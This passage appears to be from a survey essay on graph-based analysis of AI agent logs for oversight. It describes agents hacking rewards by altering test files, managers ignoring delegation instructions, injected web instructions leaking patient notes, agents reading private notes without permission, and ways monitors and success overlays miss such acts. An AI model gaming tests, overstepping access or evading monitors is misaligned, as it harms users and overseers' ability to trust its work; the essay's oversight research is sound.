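Separating calls from replies can also hide skipped steps. In the fictional log, the 97 untested submissions stand out because an arrow leads directly from "edit" to "submit". If a "reply" step followed every action, those runs would go from "edit" to "reply" and then from "reply" to "submit". Tested runs use both of those arrows too, so the graph would not show that the test was missing. Treating an action and its result as one step avoids this problem.

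The SWE-agent data are consistent with this problem. Knowing the previous label reduced the uncertainty about the next one from 2.16 bits to 1.06, and also knowing the label before that reduced it to 0.80. In Dar's corpus of code-scanner warnings, knowing the second label back reduced the uncertainty by at most 0.02 bits. The replies probably account for part of the difference, since an analyst who knows only that the last message was a reply has to look one step further back to find out what the agent did.

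To measure precision, Cho and colleagues checked whether their graphs rejected invalid runs, counting a run as rejected if any step had no matching arrow in the graph. The graphs rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps had been shuffled. This test is easy to pass when runs are long. Runs in the SWE-agent data average 87 steps, and even a graph that allowed 90% of all possible transitions would reject about 99.99% of random sequences of that length.

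The researchers also made single changes to real runs, which is a harder test. The graphs rejected at least 90% of runs with two neighbouring steps swapped or an extra step added. They were worse at detecting a missing step. On the telecom section of tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, 39% of runs with one step deleted still replayed perfectly. A skipped check is a missing step, so perfect fitness does not show that a run includes every step it should.

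Cho and colleagues also asked whether different models need different graphs. The tau2-bench data contain runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A graph built from all four models' runs had a fitness of 1.000 on each model. Such a graph includes nearly every transition that any of the models made, so it would fit all four even if they had little in common.

A better test is to build the graph from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. Average fitness in this test was 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts around a model shape the graph more than the model does. That seems right about which transitions occur, at least on these tasks, but the models still differed in how often they made each transition, as they did in Dar's graphs. Most of the labels were also tool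 names, so two models could use a tool for very different purposes without any change in fitness. A company that replaced its model could therefore find that the old graph still fitted almost perfectly, yet learn little about whether the new model was safe.

### What developers have found with mined graphs

Mined graphs had already helped some developers improve their agents. In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth (2025) studied an agent that answers questions about semiconductor suppliers by writing database queries. It can search for a company, ask for a description of what the database holds about it, or run a query. The researchers ran 69 questions ten times each, divided the 690 runs by whether the agent had rated itself successful, and compared the graphs mined from the two groups. In the runs it rated unsuccessful, the agent went straight from a search to a query 14% of the time,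 compared with 9% in the runs it rated successful.

Querying early may not have caused the failures, since hard questions could have led to both. To test this, the researchers added rules about the order of actions to the prompt, along with the agent's limit of ten cycles. Early querying fell from 10% to 5%, and the agent's answers improved on questions that required following one, two or three links in the database. On three-link questions, the F1 score, which combines the correctness and completeness of the results, rose from 0.16 to 0.26. On four-link questions it fell from 0.20 to 0.16, which the researchers attribute to the more rigid procedure. Meanwhile, the share of runs that the agent rated successful fell from 69% to 65%, so its ratings may have been a poor way to divide the runs.

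In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) give an example more relevant to safety, a calculator built with CrewAI, software for running teams of agents. One agent broke a formula into operations, another calculated the result with arithmetic tools, and a manager coordinated them. The manager was instructed to delegate and never to call tools itself. The researchers ran the calculator 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, and mined the logs.

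In most runs, the manager did the arithmetic itself. Removing the tools from its configuration reduced this but didn't stop it, and only stricter wording in the task and the manager's instructions confined tool use to the calculator agent. The problem was visible in the graph because each label combined the agent's name with the tool's name. If the labels had named only the tool, an addition by the manager would have looked the same as one by the calculator. The problem was also easier to notice because it was common. More rarely, the calculator agent used a tool for evaluating parentheses although the formula had none. The logs showed that the model had added the parentheses itself.

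Fournier and colleagues also calculated that more than 298 runs must reach a branching point for an analyst to have a 95% chance of seeing a branch that agents take there 1% of the time. Only 122 of their 290 runs reached the point they examined, so they would have needed about 418 more. By the same formula, an analyst would need about 1,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in 0.3% of runs, such as altering the test file in the fictional log. If it appeared only once, the method of Cho and colleagues would probably remove it, because that method removes most transitions with a count of one.

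Some problems don't change the path. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) uses a mined graph to organise runs before looking at the text inside each node. The nodes are calls to a language model, grouped by their system prompt (the standing instructions for that call). In one example, an agent controls access to a protected resource. It has instructions to reject users who are "unauthorized and untrusted", but it is unclear whether a user has to be both. The researchers asked it 100 times about the same authorised but untrusted user and got 98 valid runs.

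The mined graph had three nodes: the main agent and two helpers that checked the user's status. The graph did not show that the agent was inconsistent about whom to admit. The researchers found this by clustering the text of its final answers. One cluster of 58 answers allowed users unless they were both unauthorised and untrusted, while another 37 refused access. After the method added clearer rules to the prompt, accuracy rose from 0.50 to between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the model.

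David and colleagues then used the method to rewrite the prompts of agents on four benchmarks. Scores rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points over the original prompts, and the method did about as well as the best techniques that search for better prompts by trial and error. The researchers also removed or changed seven parts of the method in turn to see which mattered. They did not test the graph this way, so the experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from it.

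## Graphs of a single run: order, phases and data dependencies

A reviewer can use a pooled graph to find a few runs worth opening, but each of those runs is still a long list of steps. Drawing a single run as a graph makes some patterns easier to see. If an agent opens the same file at steps 4, 31 and 77, a list has three entries far apart, while a graph with one node per distinct action has three arrows into the same node. A graph can also show that an agent repeated the same cycle of actions, or that it never reached a phase it should have, such as testing.

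### Actions and phases

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Graphectory, a graph of this kind for coding agents. Each node is a distinct action, identified by its type and arguments, so an agent that opens client.py twice and settings.py once produces two nodes. Each node stores the steps at which the agent took the action, whether the action succeeded each time and what the agent saw. The graph has no nodes for the agent's written reasoning.

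Graphectory has two kinds of edge. Temporal edges connect each action to the next and are labeled with the step number. Structural edges connect an action on a directory to an action on a file inside it, or an action on a file to an action on a block of code in that file. Comparing the two shows whether the agent narrowed its search steadily. In one run, the agent entered the wrong directory, went back to the parent and then found the right one, so a temporal edge ran opposite to the structural edges.

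The program then assigns each action to a phase: localization (finding the bug), patching, validation, or "general" for anything else, such as submitting. Some tools always belong to one phase. For the others, the program applies rules based on whether the agent is working on a test file and whether it has already changed the code. Running a test counts as localization before the first patch, because the agent is probably reproducing the bug, and as validation afterward.

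Langutory is the resulting sequence of phases, written as a string in which a number counts consecutive repeats of a phase. Liu and colleagues give the example of two runs on the same bug in Django, a web framework. With the model Devstral-small, the coding agent SWE-agent produced L₅P₅LPV, meaning five localization actions, five patching actions, then one each of localization, patching and validation. With DeepSeek-V3, it produced L₆P. Both runs fixed the bug, but the second string has no V because the agent submitted its patch without testing it. The graph of the first run also shows the agent repeating a failed edit and then reopening a file it had already read.

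An analyst can compare these strings with the plan in the agent's instructions, which for SWE-agent is to localize, patch and validate. An agent may return to a phase, but skipping a phase or doing the phases out of order counts as a violation.

A skipped phase is not always a mistake. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent and treated reproducing the bug as a separate phase. GPT-5 mini often skipped this phase on easy bugs, where the description probably contained enough information to find the fault. With Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones, but there was no such difference with GPT-5 mini. The phase labels seem reliable, since the labeling rules and two human annotators agreed almost perfectly on 320 actions (Fleiss' kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement).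 However, that sample contained only the first action of each phase in a run, so it is weaker evidence for the labels on later actions.

Even a correctly applied phase label can hide reward hacking. In the fictional log, the 97 runs without a test become LP, and the missing V is easy to see. The three runs that alter the test file become LPV₂, because Graphectory's rules count an edit to a test file after a patch as validation. A reviewer who looked only at the phases would conclude that these agents had been especially thorough. The full graph still has a node naming the test file, but the reviewer would have to notice it.

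### Successful and failed runs

Liu and colleagues ran two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four models, on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The program analysed all 4,000 runs in under four minutes.

Runs that failed to fix the bug generally had larger graphs with more loops. For example, on bugs of medium difficulty, the most common pattern for SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 was LPV in successful runs and LPVPV, with a second round of patching and validation, in failed runs. With Claude Sonnet 4, however, graph size did not reliably separate success from failure, because the model explored and tested extensively either way. Successful runs almost always ended in validation, while failed runs often ended with the agent still looking for the bug or changing the code.

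Hard bugs lead to both longer runs and more failures, which is another reason not to treat a large graph as a sign of failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 bugs. Among runs on the same bug, the relationship reversed, and successful runs tended to be longer. Differences between agents could explain some of this, since a better agent may also work for longer.

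The kinds of action an agent took were more consistently associated with success than the number of actions. Agents that gathered context before editing and spent more of their steps on testing succeeded more often. One agent fixed a bug in 37 actions with a single edit to the source code. Another took 36 actions on the same bug, but made 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

Successful runs also contained a lot of wasted work. Liu and colleagues used simple rules to flag suspicious patterns in a sample of 600 runs, read the flagged runs, and then searched all 4,000 for the nine inefficiencies they had identified. Four concerned localization, such as viewing overlapping parts of the same file, and five concerned editing, such as replacing a piece of text with itself. In an extreme case, an agent tried and failed to edit one file 183 times before reaching its spending limit.

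These inefficiencies were less common in successful runs but still widespread. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded more often than weaker models but also had more of the localization patterns, so some of what the rules count as waste may be careful reading.

Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, found similar differences among newer agents, including Claude Code and Codex. In one example from their 2,500 runs, two agents fixed the same bug, one in 10 steps without a failed action and the other in 49 steps with repeated failures. Across many runs, their rules for detecting bad patterns were mainly useful as signs of which tasks were difficult, and repeated searching was the most consistent sign. Shu and colleagues warn against using the rules to explain why a particular run failed.

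### Correcting an agent while it works

Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that updates the graph and checks for problems after every step. If the agent violates the plan or repeats a cycle of actions, the monitor deletes the latest step from the agent's history and sends a message, such as an instruction to validate the patch before submitting. If the agent stays too long in one phase, for example by searching for five steps without an edit, the monitor keeps the step and adds advice. The checks take less than 10 milliseconds.

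To test the monitor, the researchers started with 153 problematic SWE-agent runs. They repeated each one three times without the monitor and kept the 86 cases in which the problem occurred at least twice. They then ran the agent on these cases with the monitor.

| Model | Cases | Bugs fixed without monitor | Bugs fixed with monitor | Change | Average steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | +23.5 points | 38.1 → 26.6 |
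| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | +13.0 points | 41.4 → 28.3 |
| Devstral-small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | +6.9 points | 99.5 → 39.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that the monitor improved the resolution rate by 11.9% on average, which is a gain in percentage points. The rate roughly doubled, from about 9 of 86 bugs to 19 of 85 (the percentages imply that one result is missing).

However, the comparison is biased in favour of the monitor. Without the monitor, a bug counted as fixed only if the agent fixed it in every repeated run that showed the problem, whereas with the monitor one success was apparently enough. An agent with a 50% chance of fixing a bug would succeed twice in a row only 25% of the time, so the fix rate could have risen even if the monitor had no effect.

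The researchers also report that 94.1% of the problematic cases became non-problematic. This matches the share in which the agent no longer went in cycles (about 80 of 85), but the agent still violated the plan in about 11 of the 85. Part of the reduction in cycles may be automatic, because the monitor deletes steps that complete a cycle and updates the graph.

These results all concern efficiency and success; the experiment did not test whether the monitor made agents safer. Under its rules, the monitor would not react to an agent that followed the plan perfectly and then emailed a password to a stranger. Anyone using such a monitor for oversight would also need a separate record of the deleted steps, since they could include an unsafe action.

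### "Came after" and "depended on"

A temporal edge shows only that one action came after another. The second action may depend on something the agent read fifty steps earlier rather than on the first action. A provenance graph records these dependencies by connecting each piece of information to the step that produced it and the steps that used it.

Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant for a team dinner. At step 2, it opens a colleague's personnel file to check for allergies, and the file also mentions that the colleague will be on medical leave from 3 June. The agent compares restaurants and checks calendars in steps 3 to 19, then emails the restaurant at step 20. In one run, the email gives only the date and the number of guests. In another, the email also says that a guest might cancel because of medical leave starting on 3 June.

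Both runs have the same order graph, apart from the text of the email stored in the last node:

open personnel file → search restaurants → … → check calendar → send email

The only arrow into "send email" comes from the calendar. Adding an "eventually-follows" edge from the personnel file to the email would not help, because the agent opened the file before sending the email in both runs. In a dependency graph, only the second run has this path:

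open personnel file → medical leave from 3 June → send email

The path gives the reviewer a specific disclosure to check, but it doesn't show that the disclosure was wrong, since the colleague might have asked the agent to mention the leave. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish between influencing a decision and supporting it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being a good reason for it, so a reviewer who knows exactly where an action came from may still have to decide whether it was justified.

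### Recovering the dependencies

Any log records the order of steps, but usually not the dependencies between them. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) divides these dependencies into three types according to the evidence for them. An observed dependency is visible in the log, as when two steps access the same file. A declared one comes from extra logging added to record dependencies, and an inferred one rests on an assumption.

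Even an observed dependency shows only that two steps accessed the same thing, not that the second relied on the first. Assumed dependencies can be much less reliable. If an analyst assumes that every step used all the earlier ones, a run of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 dependencies, or 190 for the restaurant booking. Every email would then depend on every file the agent had opened, and the number of dependencies would be determined only by the length of the run.

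*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that recovers dependencies from ordinary logs. Its graphs have separate nodes for tool calls and data, with arrows from each call to the data it produced and from that data to later calls that used it. The program first looks for exact matches, such as a file name or web address that one call returned and a later call contained. It then looks for weaker evidence, such as shared values or search terms, and marks these links as candidates.

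A language model can suggest changes to the graph, but the program rejects any that refer to nonexistent nodes, make a step depend on a later one or break the graph's format. Reviewers can still see which links came from exact matches, which are candidates and which the model edited.

In the restaurant example, an exact match would probably find the link if the agent had attached the personnel file to the email. If it had copied only the date, the link would be a candidate. If it had written that a guest would be "off sick from early summer", the program might find no shared words.

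AgentTrails can also join the graphs of several runs. It summarizes each tool call by features such as the tool, its inputs and outputs, the neighbouring nodes and the original sources of its data. It then calculates a weighted similarity between calls,

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …,

where each s compares one feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. Similar calls form a cluster, which becomes one node in the joined graph. Dependencies between the same two clusters become one edge, labeled with its support. Two runs that did the same work in a different order can therefore line up, which they often would not in a pooled directly-follows graph.

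Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on two tasks. In the first, an agent calculates a transition frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph shows several physical quantities feeding into one intermediate value, which the agent uses in two separate calculations before combining their results. A reader can check what the final answer depends on without searching the log. The second task is to analyse cancer data. The highest-scoring run goes fairly directly from loading two datasets to the final analysis, while the next two runs contain extra calls off the main path, which Wu and colleagues suggest could be removed.

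The demonstrations don't measure how often the recovered dependencies are correct. Wu and colleagues labeled 234 dependencies in ten runs by hand, but they give no figures for the preliminary results, which they call "promising." They have not systematically tuned or tested the similarity weights, or assessed how the system handles very long runs or large collections. They also report no test of whether the graphs help people. More broadly, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the complete chain of provenance.

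Zhao tested whether dependencies help predict which runs will fail. On six datasets, he compared the recovered dependencies with rewired ones, in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps but not the same ones. The two predicted failure about equally well, with an average AUROC difference of −0.0003. The test could have missed a real effect, because the rewiring could not change two of its four measurements. Still, the case for dependency graphs is currently stronger for tracing a particular piece of information than for predicting failure.

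### Tracing information that has changed form

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) tests this kind of tracing with a program called NeuroTaint, which checks completed logs for information that travelled from a source, such as a web page or an email, to a sensitive action, such as sending a message. In one test case, a web page contains a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in a research memo and to reword it rather than quote it. To detect such rewording, NeuroTaint compares embeddings of the source and the outgoing text. It also splits long documents into pieces so that it doesn't miss a single paragraph copied from a long page.

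A source can also influence an action even if none of its text appears in the action. For example, a fake policy email might lead an agent to forward later messages to an attacker. When NeuroTaint finds no matching text, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained something neutral. This is weaker evidence than a copied sentence because it relies on the model's judgment about a hypothetical.

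Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios, half of which had a real flow of information from the source to the action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, a method that treats a route from a source to a sensitive action as strong evidence of a flow, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. They designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint was built to find, which probably helped it. But FIDES raised false alarms in more than half of the scenarios without a real flow, which shows that a reviewer can conclude little from a route alone.

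NeuroTaint's false alarm rate of 8% could also be a problem if leaks are rare. If one message in 1,000 contained private data, there would be about 80 false alarms for every real leak. The rate may be lower on ordinary messages, since most of the false alarms came from cases designed to be difficult, such as an outgoing text on the same topic as the source. When NeuroTaint finds a real flow, a person still has to decide whether it was harmful.

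## Regions of the graph where runs fail

Tracing a single run takes time, so a reviewer has to choose which runs, and which parts of them, to look at first. If the reviewer knows which runs succeeded, a pooled graph can help by showing where successful and failed runs went. The usual method is an outcome overlay, which labels each state with the success rate of the runs that visited it. Software can then colour the states from red (low) to green (high).

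### Colouring states by outcome

Suppose a scorer passes 803 of the 1,000 runs in the fictional log: 540 of the 600 simplest runs, 240 of the 300 that tested twice, 20 of the 97 that never tested, and all three that altered the test file. Each run counts once for every state it visited.

| State | Runs | Passed | Success rate | Smoothed rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| read, edit, submit (each) | 1,000 | 803 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
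| test | 903 | 783 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| alter test | 3 | 3 | 100% | 87.5% |

The last column corrects for states with few visits by adding half a success and half a failure to each one:

smoothed rate = (successes + ½) / (runs + 1).

This barely changes a state with hundreds of runs but pulls a rarely visited one toward 50%.

The correction is necessary because two or three runs give little evidence about a state's success rate. If two runs visit a state where the true success rate is 50%, both will fail 25% of the time. In a graph with 40 such states, about ten would look like dead ends by chance, and another ten like guaranteed successes. Even with a true success rate of 77%, both runs would fail about one time in twenty.

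Smoothing raises this state's success rate from 0 to 0.5/3, or 17%. A state where 30 of 100 runs succeeded stays at 30%. A reviewer who sorted by smoothed rate, lowest first, would look at the first state before the second, even though the evidence against the second is much stronger. Showing the number of runs next to the colour would make this mistake less likely.

A low rate also doesn't mean that the state caused the failures. As *RewardFlow* (2026) points out, successful and failed runs of the same task can reach the same states, so each state's rate also reflects everything that happened before and after it. Pooling different tasks makes this worse, because a state that occurs mainly in hard tasks will have a low rate whatever the agent does there. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench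 bugs. It fixed 77 bugs every time and never fixed 28, so the outcome of a run depended mostly on the bug. Drawing a separate graph for each task avoids this problem but leaves few runs in each graph.

### Productive cores and traps

In *TRACEGRAPH*, Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw one graph per task. Their data contain 7,329 runs by five models on 427 tasks, or about 17 per task. The tasks include fixing bugs, serving customers and searching the web.

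TraceGraph first describes each step with a set of keys, such as the tool, the type of action, the file, any error in the result, and whether the step came early, midway or late in the run. The similarity of two steps is the total weight of the keys they share, divided by the total weight of all keys in either step. Rare keys weigh more. Suppose "edit" has a weight of 1, an error has a weight of 3, and each file name has a weight of 4. If two edits change the same file but only one returns an error, their similarity is 5/8, or 0.63. If both return errors but they change different files, their similarity is 4/12, or 0.33.

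The program links two steps if each is among the other's six most similar steps. It then divides the linked steps into blocks, which are groups that would stay connected if any one step were removed. These blocks are the states, and a typical task has about 16 of them. Because links represent similarity, the order of events comes only from following each run from block to block.

TraceGraph uses outcomes only after the blocks are fixed. It subtracts the task average from each block's smoothed success rate, then repeatedly mixes the result with the scores of neighbouring blocks. It labels the top quarter of the positive blocks "productive cores" and the bottom quarter of the negative ones "traps". Because these cut-offs are relative, every task with a negative block has at least one trap, even if the differences between its blocks are due to chance.

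Nian and colleagues describe each run by three events. Access means the run reached a core, trap exposure means it entered a trap, and repair means it entered a trap and later reached a core. On one Django bug, for example, DeepSeek-R1 entered a trap and got back to a core, Gemini-2.5-Flash went directly to the core, and Qwen3-Next moved back and forth between two blocks without escaping.

On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, successful runs were 40 percentage points less likely than failed ones to enter a trap. On SWE-bench, the two groups did not clearly differ in how likely they were to enter a trap, but successful runs were 11 points more likely to make a repair. This difference between benchmarks makes sense, since an agent can usually undo a bad edit but may not be able to undo a change to a customer's account.

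The largest difference on every benchmark was in access, but this result is partly circular. Cores are places where successful runs went, and with only 17 runs per task, each run affects whether its own path counts as a core. Nian and colleagues therefore present the regions as descriptions of past runs, not predictions.

Two annotators also checked the graphs without seeing the outcomes or the models' names. They judged 84.8% of pairs of steps from the same block to be similar, compared with 40.2% of pairs from different blocks. The blocks are therefore meaningful but rough, and often separate steps a person would put together. The gap between the two percentages was 89 points on SWE-bench but only 25 on the command-line tasks.

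The labels "core" and "trap" matched human judgment less well. The annotators saw productive progress in 34% of the core blocks they examined and 16% of the trap blocks. They judged 36% of the trap blocks to be exploration. In one such block, agents read scattered parts of a file without settling on a fix. Most runs that did this failed, but reading different parts of a file is also a normal part of fixing a bug.

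### Helping an agent out of a trap

Nian and colleagues then tested whether they could use the traps to help agents during a run. Their detector compared each new step of a SWE-bench run with steps from past traps. It fired if the agent was about to edit or submit and the step resembled a trap closely enough. When it fired, the researchers copied the agent's workspace and conversation and let the agent continue from that point in three ways.

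Without any change, the agents fixed 40.4% of the bugs. When the researchers raised the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, the rate rose to 43.5%, a gain of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.9). With a note telling the agent to reread the evidence and make one small change, the rate was 42.9%, a gain that could be due to chance. These figures cover 616 cases from three models that were not in the original data.

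The gain from a higher temperature is probably real but small, and it is weak evidence that the traps mark the right moments to step in. The researchers did not report making the same changes at randomly chosen steps, so a higher temperature might have helped just as much at other steps. An agent in a "trap" still had a 40% chance of success without help. In one case the note led the agent to a fix that was too narrow and broke three tests that had passed before.

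To find where runs went wrong, Shen and colleagues restarted the agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and counted how often it succeeded. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before step 6 and in none of 32 from just after it. Step 6 was an ordinary file search that led the agent to focus on the wrong part of the code.

This was typical. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit, and 81% of these drops came at steps that only read something. The measurements are too noisy to identify the exact step in most runs, but they suggest that an overlay would often colour the wrong place. Many failed runs pass through a state such as "test fails", which the overlay would colour red although the agent had gone wrong much earlier. In 30 of the runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps,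 so the run did not fail at any single place.

Asking a language model to find the first mistake was no better. Four models did this for the same runs, and the agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps they named. Restarts are more informative, but each failed run required an average of 331 of them.

### Failures at particular screens

If somebody has scored each step, an overlay can rate a state by the actions taken there instead of by the outcome of the whole run. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate phone apps and websites, dividing the number of correct actions in a state by the number of visits to it. A model that can read images groups screens by their function, so two different-looking pages for buying an item become one state, while a page for entering a route and a similar-looking page for viewing it stay separate.

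Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents on three apps and three websites. On average, the 20% of states with the most failures accounted for 60.4% of all failures (95% confidence interval 36.1% to 76.2%). But each graph has only 7 to 17 states, so 20% means one to three of them. Some states are also visited much more than others. On the two apps and one website for which the paper gives figures, the most visited quarter of states received 52% of all steps. Agents that were equally likely to fail in every state would still have most of their failures in the most visited ones.

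The figures for rare states matter more to a reviewer. The least visited quarter of states received 4.2% of the steps. If an agent's success rate there fell from 80% to zero, its overall rate would drop by 3.3 points. Those states might include the page for deleting an account or confirming a payment, so an agent could score well overall while failing where a mistake would be most serious.

A state's average can also combine different problems. Suppose one agent often scrolls too far on a page of search results but always opens the right result, while another scrolls well but opens the wrong result. Both could have the same success rate in the state "search results". Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a rate for each transition, which would separate the scrolling errors from the wrong choices.

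To test whether identifying weak states was useful, the researchers had a second model suggest a sub-goal whenever an agent reached a state resembling one with a past error rate above 60%. This raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 points, while giving suggestions at every state lowered it by 3.2. This comparison is better evidence than TraceGraph's that it mattered where agents received help. However, the researchers built and evaluated the graphs on overlapping data in this test. On runs they had kept separate, the gain was 1.88 points, with improvements in 17 of 36 agent-task combinations, no change in 16 and declines in three.

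GUITAR takes its states from successful runs only, which is an important limit on its use as a safety tool. A screen that no successful run visited has no state of its own. If an agent left a booking site to read the user's private messages, the program would have to assign that step to the nearest state or report that nothing matched. In tests on separate runs, 3.9% of steps had no close match. A reviewer looking for unsafe detours might do better to start with those steps than with the reddest states.

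### How much the clusters lose

All these overlays assume that the states preserve what distinguishes successful runs from failed ones. Gill and colleagues, whose clustered sequences predicted success fairly well, measured how much the clustering lost. They compared it with Precog-RM, a small neural network trained on many tasks to place runs with the same outcome close together. They judge a new run by whether it lies closer to known successes or known failures of the same task. The table shows the average AUROC across three models, using the best clustered setting for each.

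| Benchmark | Clustered states | Learned representation |
|---|---:|---:|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| BFCLv3 (calling functions) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| AgentClinic (medical diagnosis) | 0.75 | 0.81 |

With about 33 runs of known outcome per task, the learned representation did better than clustering in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but usually not by much. With only one successful and one failed run, the gap on τ²-bench was much wider, at 0.87 against 0.71. The advantage disappeared on benchmarks that were missing from its training, where the learned representation did no better than an untrained network and often did worse. It also produces a score and no diagram, so a reviewer who wants to see where runs went may reasonably prefer clustering despite its slightly worse results.

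A classifier that predicted success only from which states a run visited, and how often, had an average AUROC of 0.85 across the nine combinations. Surprisingly, adding the order of neighbouring states, which the arrows show, did not change the average. For predicting success on these tasks, the colours of the states are therefore more useful than the arrows between them.

Some outcomes cannot be predicted from the record of a run. On AgentClinic, Gill and colleagues took finished interviews with simulated patients and had the model give its final diagnosis ten more times for each. In 17% to 34% of the interviews, depending on the model, between two and eight of the ten new diagnoses were correct. Because the same path can lead to success or failure, a more detailed graph would not make these outcomes predictable.

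### When success marks an unsafe state

In the fictional log, "alter test" has the highest success rate of any state, even after smoothing. All three runs that visited it hacked the reward, but the scorer passed them, so the overlay colours the state green. A reviewer who looked for trouble only in the red regions would miss the reward hacking. TraceGraph could also include the state in a productive core.

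The mistake could also affect training. RewardFlow uses a pooled graph to estimate rewards for individual actions from their paths to observed successes. If some of those successes came from reward hacking, RewardFlow could reward the steps that made the hacking possible.

This problem can affect many runs. *BenchShield* (2026) found attempts at reward hacking in 314 of 456 trajectories (69%), usually after the agent had done some legitimate work. Many attempts had no effect on the score, and reviewers can rarely tell from ordinary logs whether one did. When cheating does work, it can greatly change the results. A model's task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to a July 2026 report by eWeek, METR estimated that the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it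 counted as success, though METR considers its test unreliable at that length. An overlay drawn from those runs would depend just as heavily on whether cheating was labeled as failure or success.

Successful runs can also contain other rule violations. In *AgentS4D*, 97% of unsafe runs finished their task, so colouring the graph by task completion would show most of the unsafe behaviour in green. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined customer-service runs on τ-bench that reached the correct final result. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of these runs involved a violation, such as taking a forbidden action, inventing a policy or falsely claiming to have done something.

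Cao and colleagues propose counting a run as successful only if it also passes six checks on how the agent behaved. On retail tasks, this lowered the success rate of Mistral-Large-3 from 68% to 16% and that of Kimi-K2-Thinking from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi-K2-Thinking ahead. A language model made these judgments, and people who reviewed all 131 successes it flagged on airline tasks agreed with about 94% of the flags. They did not review runs the model had passed, so their review does not show how many violations it missed.

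An overlay can also make safe behaviour look bad. Suppose an agent needs a password that nobody has given it. In some runs it stops and asks for permission, and the scorer records a failure because the task is unfinished. In others it finds the password in a colleague's private notes and completes the task. The overlay colours the state "ask for permission" red and "open private notes" green. A system that steered agents away from red states would push them toward reading private notes without permission.

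### Labels that would show danger

A safety overlay needs a label for whether the agent did something unsafe, separate from whether it succeeded. The stricter success rate of Cao and colleagues improves on the ordinary one, but a red state could still mean either that agents failed there or that they broke a rule. The stricter rate also counts an unanswered question the same as a forbidden payment. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a language model gave each of the 1,300 runs a suspicion score, independently of whether the run passed. Scores ran from 0 for honest work to 0.85 or more for a deliberate bypass of the checks in the submitted work.

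An agent can get an undeserved pass without cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the required one. It got credit because the scorer was too lenient. A reviewer would want to know about both lenient scoring and cheating, but would fix the scorer in the first case and look into the agent's conduct in the second.

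The label should also identify where the unsafe act happened. *ATBench* (2026) labels only whole runs as safe or unsafe. That would be enough in the fictional log, where 100% of the runs through "alter test" are unsafe, compared with 0.3% of those through "read". Whole-run labels would be much less useful if the unsafe act were part of a common state. If three agents read a password file and the graph recorded this as "read", still only 0.3% of the runs through that state would be unsafe.

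*HINTBench* (2026) labels each risky step and its type of risk in runs where the user's request was harmless. An analyst could use these labels to count unsafe steps instead of unsafe runs. But deciding which steps to label is difficult. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the first action that would cause a concrete hazard. Where no reliable label existed, a language model proposed one and two people reviewed it. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) points out that earlier steps may have helped set up an attack even though each looked harmless. If an agent copies a customer list to a temporary folder and later sends it to a stranger, marking only the second step would leave the first looking safe.

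The smoothing would have to change too. Adding half an unsafe run and half a safe one to each state would give a state with two safe visits an unsafe rate of 17%, more than 50 times the fictional log's average of 0.3%. The graph would then show many false alarms at its least visited states. Pulling each rate toward the overall average would avoid this, and "alter test" would still stand out at 75%.

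Someone also has to find and label unsafe acts before the graph can show where they occur. Reviewers could label a sample of runs and use the overlay to choose which of the others to read. This would help them find more cases of problems they already know about, but if the sample lacked some kind of unsafe act, the states where it occurs would look safe.

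## What counts as a deviation: checking a run against the graph

A reviewer without labels for unsafe acts can still look for deviations, which are steps or paths that differ from what the reviewer would expect based on some reference. The reference can be a written rule or plan, past runs, or other attempts at the same task.

The choice of reference matters because a run can deviate from one and match another. In the calculator that Fournier and colleagues studied, the manager did the arithmetic itself in most runs. This broke its written instructions but would not have looked unusual compared with past runs.

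### Rules and plans

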